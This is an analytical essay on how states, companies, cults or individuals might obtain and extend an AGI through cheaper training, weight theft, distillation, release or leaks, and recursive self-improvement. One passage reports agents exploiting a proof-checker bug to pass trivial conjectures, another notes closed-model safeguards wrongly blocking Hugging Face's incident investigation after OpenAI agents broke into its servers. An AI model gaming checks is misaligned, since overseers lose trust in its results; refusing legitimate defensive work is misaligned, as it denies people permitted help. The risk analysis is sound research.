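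The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The low figure matches a finding by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. Progress may look faster when measured by scores on popular tests, because developers can train a small model specifically for the kinds of problems on those tests. The small model then matches an older, larger one on the test but falls short of it elsewhere.

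Estimates of the annual saving also depend on the starting point. The first system to reach a given level is often wasteful, because its makers were in a hurry and did not know which parts of their method were necessary. Later developers can quickly remove the waste. An estimate that starts from the first system includes this one-off saving, which will look like a high annual rate if the period is short.

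A third complication is that a small model trained on a large model's answers can be very cheap to train, but only because somebody else paid for the large one. Counting only the small run overstates how fast progress would be for a group without access to a stronger model. Some improvements also save a lot on huge runs but little on small ones, so they would not help a poorly funded group much.

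Actual training budgets offer a rough check on the high figure. If the cost had fallen 60-fold a year since July 2025, a newcomer could have trained a model equal to Grok 4 for less than $2 million by December 2026. At 3-fold a year, it would still cost about $100 million. These predictions are so far apart that a few well-documented budgets from groups that did not rely on a stronger model's outputs should narrow the range considerably.

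The frontier also moves while a group catches up with a fixed capability. For example, a group might be able to spend $5 million on a run when the leading companies spend $500 million. If the cost of a given capability falls 3-fold each year, the group can match the companies' present system after 4.2 years. But if the companies raised their spending 2.4-fold each year, they would by then be spending about 3,900 times as much as the group, up from 100 times at the start, and the group would be further behind their newest systems. Spending may not grow that fast for that long, since Woodward and Rogoyski think that power, capital and data could slow it.

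A follower can also be close to the frontier overall but well behind in a particular skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that narrowed the gap with the best closed models. British and American government institutes then tested it on 41 real software flaws. The best closed models, running without their usual safeguards, achieved the most severe kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

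The lag is only partly reassuring, because an AGI that is dangerous in the wrong hands stays dangerous even if someone else has a better one. The lag protects everyone else only if the leaders use their stronger systems to defend against the weaker ones, and if the follower cannot use its AGI to catch up. For an omnicidal group that needs only a certain level of ability, the lag mainly delays when it can act.

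### What a thief would get

A thief could avoid the wait by taking the model's weights, which contain the result of all the spending on data, chips and research. RAND notes that anyone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and enough compute to run it. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI), according to Barnett, but the finished model can run on a small cluster.

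Theft also removes the developer's control. The model may refuse to help a customer commit a crime, and the company can close the customer's account. Proto Thema points out that someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's commercial service. The developer would not see what the thief was doing and could not switch off the stolen copy. It might not learn of the theft, because it would still have its own copy.

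But a thief would have only a copy of the system from a particular day, while its developer went on improving it. A later RAND report on protecting algorithmic know-how explains that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. This makes it harder to guard than weights, but it also means that a gang that stole the weights would leave most of it behind. The gang would have an excellent tool but little idea how to build the next model.

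This limitation would weaken as AI improved. A thief who stole an AGI that could do machine-learning research could get much of the missing knowledge by asking it how to proceed. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has not reached that point. The weights of a system that had reached it would be worth far more than those of any model sold today. The most valuable target might be a model the public had never heard of, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that states already have strong reasons to steal such models. It cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hacking linked to China rose by 150% in 2024, though that figure covers all kinds of targets.

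### Whom the security is meant to stop

RAND's report defines five levels of security for model weights. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from governments, security companies and AI developers. They divided attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and defined each security level by the category it should be able to stop. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also be able to stop the attackers covered by levels 1 and 2.

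| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

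Nearly all the non-state actors in these scenarios belong in the first three rows. A modern Aum Shinrikyo would be in the third, along with an engineer who has lost faith in his employer. Only states belong in the last two. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

Attackers' chances of success vary widely. For one type of attack, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20% chance and the most capable states more than 80%. These estimates cover a single step in a longer operation, not the entire theft of the weights, and the experts were picturing an ordinary technology company with basic security. However, an attacker may try many times.

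The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the measures RAND lists for level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The table is therefore more reliable about criminals and cults than about governments.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it. The Financial Times also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of both companies, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity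 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

The Financial Times story relied on anonymous sources, which calls for some caution, but Anthropic had already conceded much of it. In a risk report in August, the company said its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the level required. After the story, Anthropic said that defending against states would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection.

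A company at level 3 should usually be able to stop a rich cult or a criminal syndicate, but a company just below it may have a gap that one of them could find. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, through a contractor's access. Using a model in this way does not give anyone a copy of it, but Anthropic lost control of who could use the model on the day it launched a programme to restrict access.

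A rating of this kind measures resistance to theft and is not evidence that a theft has happened. RAND counted only one publicly known case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and neither involved a foreign intelligence service breaking in. The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that theft is hard for states or that they don't want the weights badly, because RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders go unnoticed for years. A state that had stolen a frontier model would also have good reason to use it and keep the theft secret.

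The companies could improve their security, but reaching Level 4 would require them to give up a good deal of convenience and productivity. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most. A company that fears being overtaken will be reluctant to make these changes. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Until they do, an assessor should assume that a leading state that badly wants a frontier model's weights can probably get them.

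### Distillation

People who can neither build nor steal a frontier system may be able to imitate one through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a company might collect a strong model's answers to a million programming questions and train a smaller model to give similar answers. The student can become good at programming for a fraction of what the teacher cost.

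Distillation is only a partial substitute for stealing the weights. The student model learns from the teacher model's collected answers, so it is unlikely to gain abilities that never appear in them. These include much of what the teacher could do on unfamiliar problems and anything the developer's safeguards block, all of which a thief with the weights would have. A small student may also lack the capacity to learn everything in the answers, and might copy the form of a good answer without being able to produce one when the question changes. Distillation also requires a reasonably capable student to start with, and the chips and staff to train it.

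Distillation also cannot copy a system that outsiders cannot use. If a company kept its first AGI to itself, imitators would have no outputs to train on, but thieves could still try to steal the model. However, repeating the process for each new release is easier for an imitator than for a thief. The experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks, including distillation, was very uncertain.

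In these scenarios, distillation mainly shortens the delay before a follower catches up. It would help a company in a sanctioned country much more than a cult, because the company already has a model worth improving. Distillation alone probably couldn't give anyone an AGI, since the student model would have to acquire the teacher's general ability to learn and solve new problems, not just its answers to old ones.

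### Which routes are open to whom

A follower's wait depends on its budget as well as on the rate of progress. If a frontier run now costs $1 billion, a group with $10 million could match the result in 4.2 years if progress cuts the cost by a factor of 3 each year, 2.6 years if the factor is 6, and 1.1 years if it is 60. At the same rates, a person with $10,000 would have to wait 10.5, 6.4 or 2.8 years. These estimates exclude better chips, which would shorten the waits, and the time it takes to assemble a competent team, which would lengthen them.

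The table below applies this to the main actors. "In some years" means within about six years at a middling rate of progress. The entries on theft are rough judgements that assume developers stay at about level 3, and help from an insider would change several of them.

| Actor | Build at the frontier | Build a match for today's frontier | Steal the weights | Distil a partial copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
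| United States or China | Feasible now | Feasible now | Feasible now | Feasible now |
| Other rich state | Not without foreign chips and partners | In some years, with imported chips | Feasible now, if it has a strong intelligence service | Feasible now |
| Sanctioned state with skilled hackers | Not feasible | In some years, if it can get chips | Feasible now | Feasible now |
| Founder with tens of billions of dollars | Feasible now, if working openly | Feasible now | Not feasible at level 3 | Feasible now |
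| Cult, terrorist group or criminal syndicate with $10 million | Not feasible | In some years | Not feasible at level 3, possible just below it | Feasible now for narrow skills |
| Lone person with $10,000 | Not feasible | Only at the fastest rates of progress | Not feasible | Feasible now for narrow skills |

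## Deliberate proliferation by publishing, giving away or leaking a system

A cult that could not build or steal a frontier system might still get one if somebody who has one gave the cult a copy or put the system on the internet. The cult would then need only enough chips to run it.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala asked why the creators of an AGI might willingly release it, when most discussions assumed they would try to confine it. He gave five reasons: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical or philosophical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation, for instance when the creator is close to death. He also described an AI that officially only advises a company, but nobody will risk their job by going against its advice because it has never been wrong.

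Sotala was writing about letting an AI act for itself, but the same motives apply to giving copies to other people. Someone who does that has to trust everyone who will ever hold a copy, as well as the AI. Confidence in the AI's safety is probably the most worrying of the five motives, because a careful and honest developer can have it. Such a developer could test the model, find nothing alarming and publish it, but the test results would no longer apply once recipients altered the weights.

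### Publication by a developer

The head of a company usually decides whether to publish a model's weights, and the motive is often commercial. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights made practical sense because other organisations could then run the model on their own machines. Moonshot can still earn money from its published models. The licence for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, requires a separate agreement from any company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

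Other developers publish because their customers fear losing access to foreign systems. The United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026. The restrictions made European AI more attractive, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the French company Mistral publishing its Large 4 model. Developers presumably also publish for prestige, since researchers like to work on models that other people can study.

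These motives would be weak for the first company to develop an AGI. It could charge a great deal for access, and publishing the weights would give its competitors the same system. A company in third or fourth place has much more reason to publish, because it can't win on quality but can still undercut the leaders. The first published AGI would therefore probably come from a company behind the leader.

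The follower's government would have to allow this, either because it wanted the country's technology to spread or because it didn't understand what the model could do. The developer might not understand either. A model that looks slightly below human level on release could surpass that level a year later, once users have given it better tools and further training.

### How far behind open models are

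Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives a similar figure of 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

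The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight models*).

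If these lags persisted, an open AGI would appear roughly half a year after the first closed one, but this forecast is weak. The estimates count from a closed model's release, and its developer may have been using it privately for months by then. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Some followers also depend on distillation, which would stop working if the leader kept its AGI private.

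The strongest open models of late 2026 are very capable but uneven. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which draws on real users' sessions, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 65.7% on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On a scientific version of those tasks, it scored only 38.1%, compared with Astra's 68.1%. On PostTrain Bench, which tests whether an AI can improve another model through further training, it scored 36.5%, while the leading closed models scored between 42% and 45%.

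That last result matters most for a path to ASI, and the gap is small. But a developer's own benchmark table is a poor guide to real research ability, and METR's assessment suggests that even the best closed models cannot yet do the most important research on their own. Still, if OpenAI is right to talk of an "AGI era", somebody may already have published an AGI, or may do so within months.

Safeguards in these models offer limited protection. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average, but warns that the protections on its own service do not apply when people host the model themselves. AISI points out that people who have the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse. Moonshot tried a more durable safeguard by removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. Metro Libre reports that the model still solved 81% of the problems in an internal hacking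 test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

### Transfer by a state to allies or clients

A head of government and a few advisers could decide to give a system to another country. They might want to strengthen an ally, reward a client state or keep the recipient from turning to a rival supplier.

Knowledge of nuclear weapons has spread in a similar way. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build an atomic bomb and reversed that decision two years later, but it could not take back what it had taught. China tested a bomb in 1964. Western officials believe that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and plans with Chinese text turned up in Libya about twenty years later. Soviet help may therefore have ended up benefiting Libya, which Soviet leaders presumably had not intended.

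A state with an AGI would usually do better to give a client state access to the system than to hand over the weights, because it could withdraw access if relations broke down. It might still hand over the weights if the client refused to depend on it, or needed the system in a war where connections to foreign data centres could fail. A state that was losing a war might also give away its best system out of desperation.

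An owner is perhaps most likely to give away an AGI that it considers out of date. A government with a much stronger successor might see little risk in passing on the old version, much as armies pass on old tanks. But unlike a tank, an old AGI might help its new holder build a stronger AI.

Transfers can also happen within one country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and state security ministry. That would create very few new holders, but they would have the means and motive to use it for repression or conquest.

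### Sale and the A.Q. Khan network

The best-known seller of nuclear technology was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. He took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Money was a motive, but Khan also resented the idea that a few powers should have nuclear weapons and forbid them to others. How much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales remains disputed, so it isn't clear who decided to make them.

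Khan's career shows that a trusted insider can become a supplier, and that a government may not control the people who run its most secret programme. Both lessons apply to AI, but the two cases differ in what the buyer receives. Libya needed thousands of precisely made centrifuges, and in October 2003 investigators intercepted a ship carrying parts for them. After years of effort, Libya was still a long way from a bomb when it gave up the programme, and American aircraft flew the key equipment out.

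Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and leaves the seller with the original, whereas fissile material is hard to make and its owner can't duplicate it. Copies of the weights also don't have to be made in a factory or carried by ship. A buyer who later changed their mind could hand over a disk containing the weights, but nobody could tell whether it was their only copy.

Weights resemble Khan's blueprints more than his centrifuges because they are easy to copy. Investigators later found electronic copies of bomb designs on computers in Switzerland, and they can't be sure they found them all. But a country with bomb designs still has to build a bomb, while someone with weights only has to load them onto suitable chips. The chips are the nearest equivalent of enriched uranium, and they are far easier to get because thousands of businesses use them for ordinary work.

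Weights are also awkward to sell because they are easy to copy. A buyer cannot know whether the seller has sold the same file to others, or whether someone will soon publish it for free. This should lower the price, but it gives the seller a reason to sell quickly and often.

A healthy company would probably earn more by renting out access to an AGI than by selling the weights. The likely sellers are people who can't rent out access, such as thieves and corrupt officials, or a developer that is running out of money. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its most valuable assets, and the weights might be among them. Such a sale would go through only if the government could not or did not block it.

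### Leaks by insiders who act from conviction

One employee may be able to leak a system that otherwise only a chief executive or a head of government could decide to release. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, passed information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. He later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons. An AI researcher could similarly fear one company's monopoly on AGI, and might have better grounds because a company, unlike the US government, is not elected.

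Other employees might leak the weights because they believe that knowledge should be free, or that their employer is mistreating the system. Someone who thought the company was hiding a danger would usually do better to give documents to journalists or regulators. Leaking the weights makes sense mainly to a person who wants others to have the system. That rules out most whistleblowers, but by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access to the weights, and at a developer where hundreds do, only one of them has to decide to leak.

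A leak can also start outside the company. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. The consequences were mild because LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards. For an AGI to leak, one person with strong convictions would need access to the weights, and the developer's security would have to be too weak to stop them. RAND's security level 3 is supposed to protect against disloyal employees, but the leading companies are reportedly at or just below it.

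### Why nobody can reverse a release

The weights of the leading open models total about one terabyte, according to Barnett. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters that take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Either version fits on one large hard disk. The full version would take about half a day to download over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second.

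Suppose 10,000 people download a model, and a government somehow achieves a 99.9% chance of getting each of them to delete it. On average, ten copies will survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.005%. With only ten recipients, the same effort would eliminate every copy 99% of the time, so it matters whether a system goes to a few holders or to everyone. Even if every copy were deleted, the government would not know it.

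Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, even for an unreleased model. Training spreads copies over many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state.

After a release, the authorities could make the large hosting services take the model down, which would stop casual users, and could try to control the chips needed to run it. An ordinary home computer can't run K3.1 Pro at a useful speed, but a small cluster can. Hardware also gets cheaper and copies don't degrade, so an omnicidal group that can't afford to run the model today could keep a copy until it can.

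### The open-weights letter and the replies

In July 2026 some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories in the first few days, and by 3 August there were more than 270, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

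The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer cannot control the weights after release. They oppose a ban because they think open models make AI cheaper and let customers run their own copies instead of depending on a single supplier. They also argue that if a few companies controlled all advanced AI, their systems would be single points of failure, and outsiders might not notice when something went wrong. Finally, they argue that defenders need strong AI because attackers will have it in any case.

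An incident described in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* supports the argument about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

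Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

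Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open competitors disappeared, while Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells more chips when thousands of companies run their own models, as The State of AI pointed out. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced AI from sophisticated actors. This doesn't settle who is right about attackers and defenders, but it does suggest giving more weight to what each side concedes, such as the signatories' admission that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

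Developers who test a model before release must decide which attackers to worry about. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing possible attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to spend. A model that adds little to a state laboratory's abilities may greatly help a patient but unskilled group. An AGI might give such a group the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, leaving money and infrastructure as its main obstacles. Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, so a reassuring test result may not apply to the attackers who pose the threat.

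Developers also often ask how much risk a model adds to what is already available, which Zhang calls marginal risk. This is a sensible question about a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, each release can look harmless even as the combined risk becomes dangerous. An AGI could reach the public through a series of releases that each developer thought added nothing new.

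### Which arguments survive if the model is an AGI

The economic arguments still hold, but they are mostly arguments for giving people access to an AGI rather than for releasing the system itself. A hospital or a small business could get nearly all the benefits through a service whose operator could still watch for misuse. The customer would lose some privacy and independence, which matters a good deal if the supplier is a foreign company that might cut off access.

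AGI strengthens the worry about concentrated power because it could replace the people whose refusal has stopped coups in the past. Publishing the weights would be an imperfect remedy. If each copy needs 16 chips, a company with 400,000 chips could run 25,000 copies, while a group with 160 chips could run ten. Publication would therefore mostly spread power among those who already own many chips, and it would equip small groups that want to do harm. Giving control of the system to several governments or independent bodies might prevent a monopoly, provided they did not collude, and would create far fewer holders than publication.

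The argument about defenders depends on how quickly they can act. Software companies can fix a flaw within days of finding it, although Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The argument is much weaker for a pandemic. It may not apply at all to a group that is quietly turning its copy into an ASI, because other people cannot use their copies to stop it unless somebody knows where to look.

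Open scrutiny would still help researchers understand an AGI and build safer successors. But if they found a dangerous flaw, the developer could not correct the copies already in circulation, whereas it could correct a closed model.

The signatories are also right that closed models can fail or fall into the wrong hands. A leading state may be able to steal a closed AGI, but keeping it closed may still deny it to cults and criminal gangs, which are less able to steal it and, in some cases, more willing to use it for mass killing.

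Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests also still applies to AGI, but the testing would be harder than it is now. An evaluator can examine a model as it is on the day of release. For an AGI, the evaluator would also have to judge what the most dangerous of its future holders could turn it into, given several years and the AGI's own help.

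## Getting from AGI to ASI with fewer resources than the leading laboratories

Someone who receives a copy of an AGI starts with the same system as its developer, but usually with far less compute. If each copy needs 16 chips to run, a group with 4,000 chips can run 250 copies, while a company with 400,000 chips can run 25,000. Whether the group's 250 copies could produce an ASI depends on how much of AI progress comes from thinking, which the copies can do a lot of, and how much comes from experiments and training runs that need more chips than the group has.

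### How the loop works

Recursive self-improvement happens in rounds. In each round, the group that holds the AGI sets copies of it to work on AI research, and the copies think of changes, write the code, run experiments and keep whatever helps. Some changes make the model better, so each copy does more useful research. Others reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips support more copies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as AK/c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for inference, and c is the compute that one copy needs at the start. If A starts at 1 and research doubles it, a group that started with 250 copies can run 500 on the same chips.

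Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. Suppose the first takes six months. The second will be harder, because the copies have already found the easiest improvements, but twice as many copies will be working on it. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes four and a half months, the third takes less than three and a half, and the pace keeps rising. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen, so the system keeps improving but ever more slowly.

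*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. In the example above, the first doubling takes six months in both cases, so someone who watched the group for only that long could not tell the two cases apart.

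A small group would also have fewer ways to improve its AGI. Repeating Grok 4's training run on 4,000 of the same chips would take seven years, so the group couldn't retrain its AGI from scratch in any useful time. It could train the existing model further, make it cheaper to run, or give it better tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies of a model can also save effort by reusing each other's work, such as programs and proofs, which requires no training. *递归自我改进* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes an experimental system called ELITE that raised a model's score on a set of programming tasks from 60.0% to 85.6% by changing only the software around the model. It is unclear how far such gains can go. According to Genewein and colleagues, giving today's models more compute to think with soon stops helping.

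### What slows it down

Even a brilliant AI researcher has to test ideas, and testing takes compute. Optimists think better reasoning can replace much of that compute, since a good researcher chooses experiments carefully and learns more from each. Sceptics think the important ideas eventually need large experiments, however clever the researcher.

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this by studying how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as the prices of both changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stalls progress, unless ideas become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider implausible. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58. The second, based on how many experiments near the size of the best current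 models each company could afford, gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that thinking can't replace such experiments at all. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute. The data are too weak to choose between the two models.

The group could experiment on small models instead. A training run one-thousandth the size of Grok 4's would occupy the group's 4,000 chips for about two and a half days. But lessons from small models don't always carry over to large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier, but by only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 98 at the frontier and less than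 8 at small scale.

Another possible explanation is more hopeful for an AGI holder with few resources. Developers have expected more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. An AGI that had to improve itself on fixed compute would have a strong incentive to look for them. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement might still be feasible this way, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

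Returns to research also fall as the easy gains run out. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, six AI models started from a highly optimised version and made only small contributions, though each could spend up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars, whereas human contributors kept finding them at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

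*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot soon clears the branches it can reach, and a second robot of the same height would find little left. Similarly, the group's 250 near-identical copies might run out of ideas together. An AGI could presumably find ideas that the models METR tested could not, but its holder would face the same problem once those ran out.

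Fast progress on one part of the work can also leave another part as the bottleneck. If half the cost of training comes from a step the AI can't improve, eliminating the other half only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Checking the results is expensive too. In one study that 虎嗅网 describes, verification accounted for between 75% and 94% of the cost of self-improvement. A holder in a hurry could skip much of it, but might then raise the system's score without improving the system. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and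 tried to alert the organisers. If this happened in an AI research project with few people watching, the holder might spend months building on worthless results.

Finally, some knowledge comes only from the physical world. An AI can propose a new drug in seconds, but testing it means waiting for cells and patients to respond, and building a chip factory takes years. This limits the breadth of the resulting system more than it slows software research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A small holder might therefore get a system that is far beyond human level in those fields but lacks the laboratory it would need to master biology or engineering. Such a system would be a proto-ASI rather than an ASI, though possibly a very dangerous one.

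### What the laboratories have measured

The best evidence on automated AI research comes from companies with huge amounts of compute and many human experts. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegated.

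The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems. Ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers working on the first stage of training credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's programming assistant, and one credited it with key insights. But the researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring attributed all the ideas they named to people.

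Claude writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding agent, and each person produces about eight times as much code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If both figures are roughly right, the pace of progress has at most doubled while code output has risen eightfold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the coming year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which appeared shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. The estimate is very uncertain and the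 faster pace has lasted only about a year, so the evidence does not establish a sustained doubling.

None of this shows that a better system becomes better at making the next one, which the loop requires. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's internal "RSI Index", and its predecessor scored 41.7%, but 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) explains that the index measures how well a model can take part in AI research, not whether research is accelerating. The same article describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. Its developers did not show that the later versions were better at improving anything. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that some systems have improved the way they make later changes, in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

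The spending figures suggest that a rich outsider could copy part of how the laboratories work. OpenAI's average researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, or about $880,000 a year. Twenty researchers working this way would need $17.5 million a year, which a billionaire could easily afford, and somebody with their own copy of the model might pay less. However, this figure doesn't include the chips for the agents' experiments, which are harder to match.

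### Can software progress alone sustain the loop?

If the loop can run on better software alone, a holder might not need many more chips than they started with. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed human staff. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks.

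Progress accelerates in this model if two conditions hold:

- efficiency: λη/β > 1
- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

In this model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is 1 if researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do. η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and μ measures how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. σ measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less on another.

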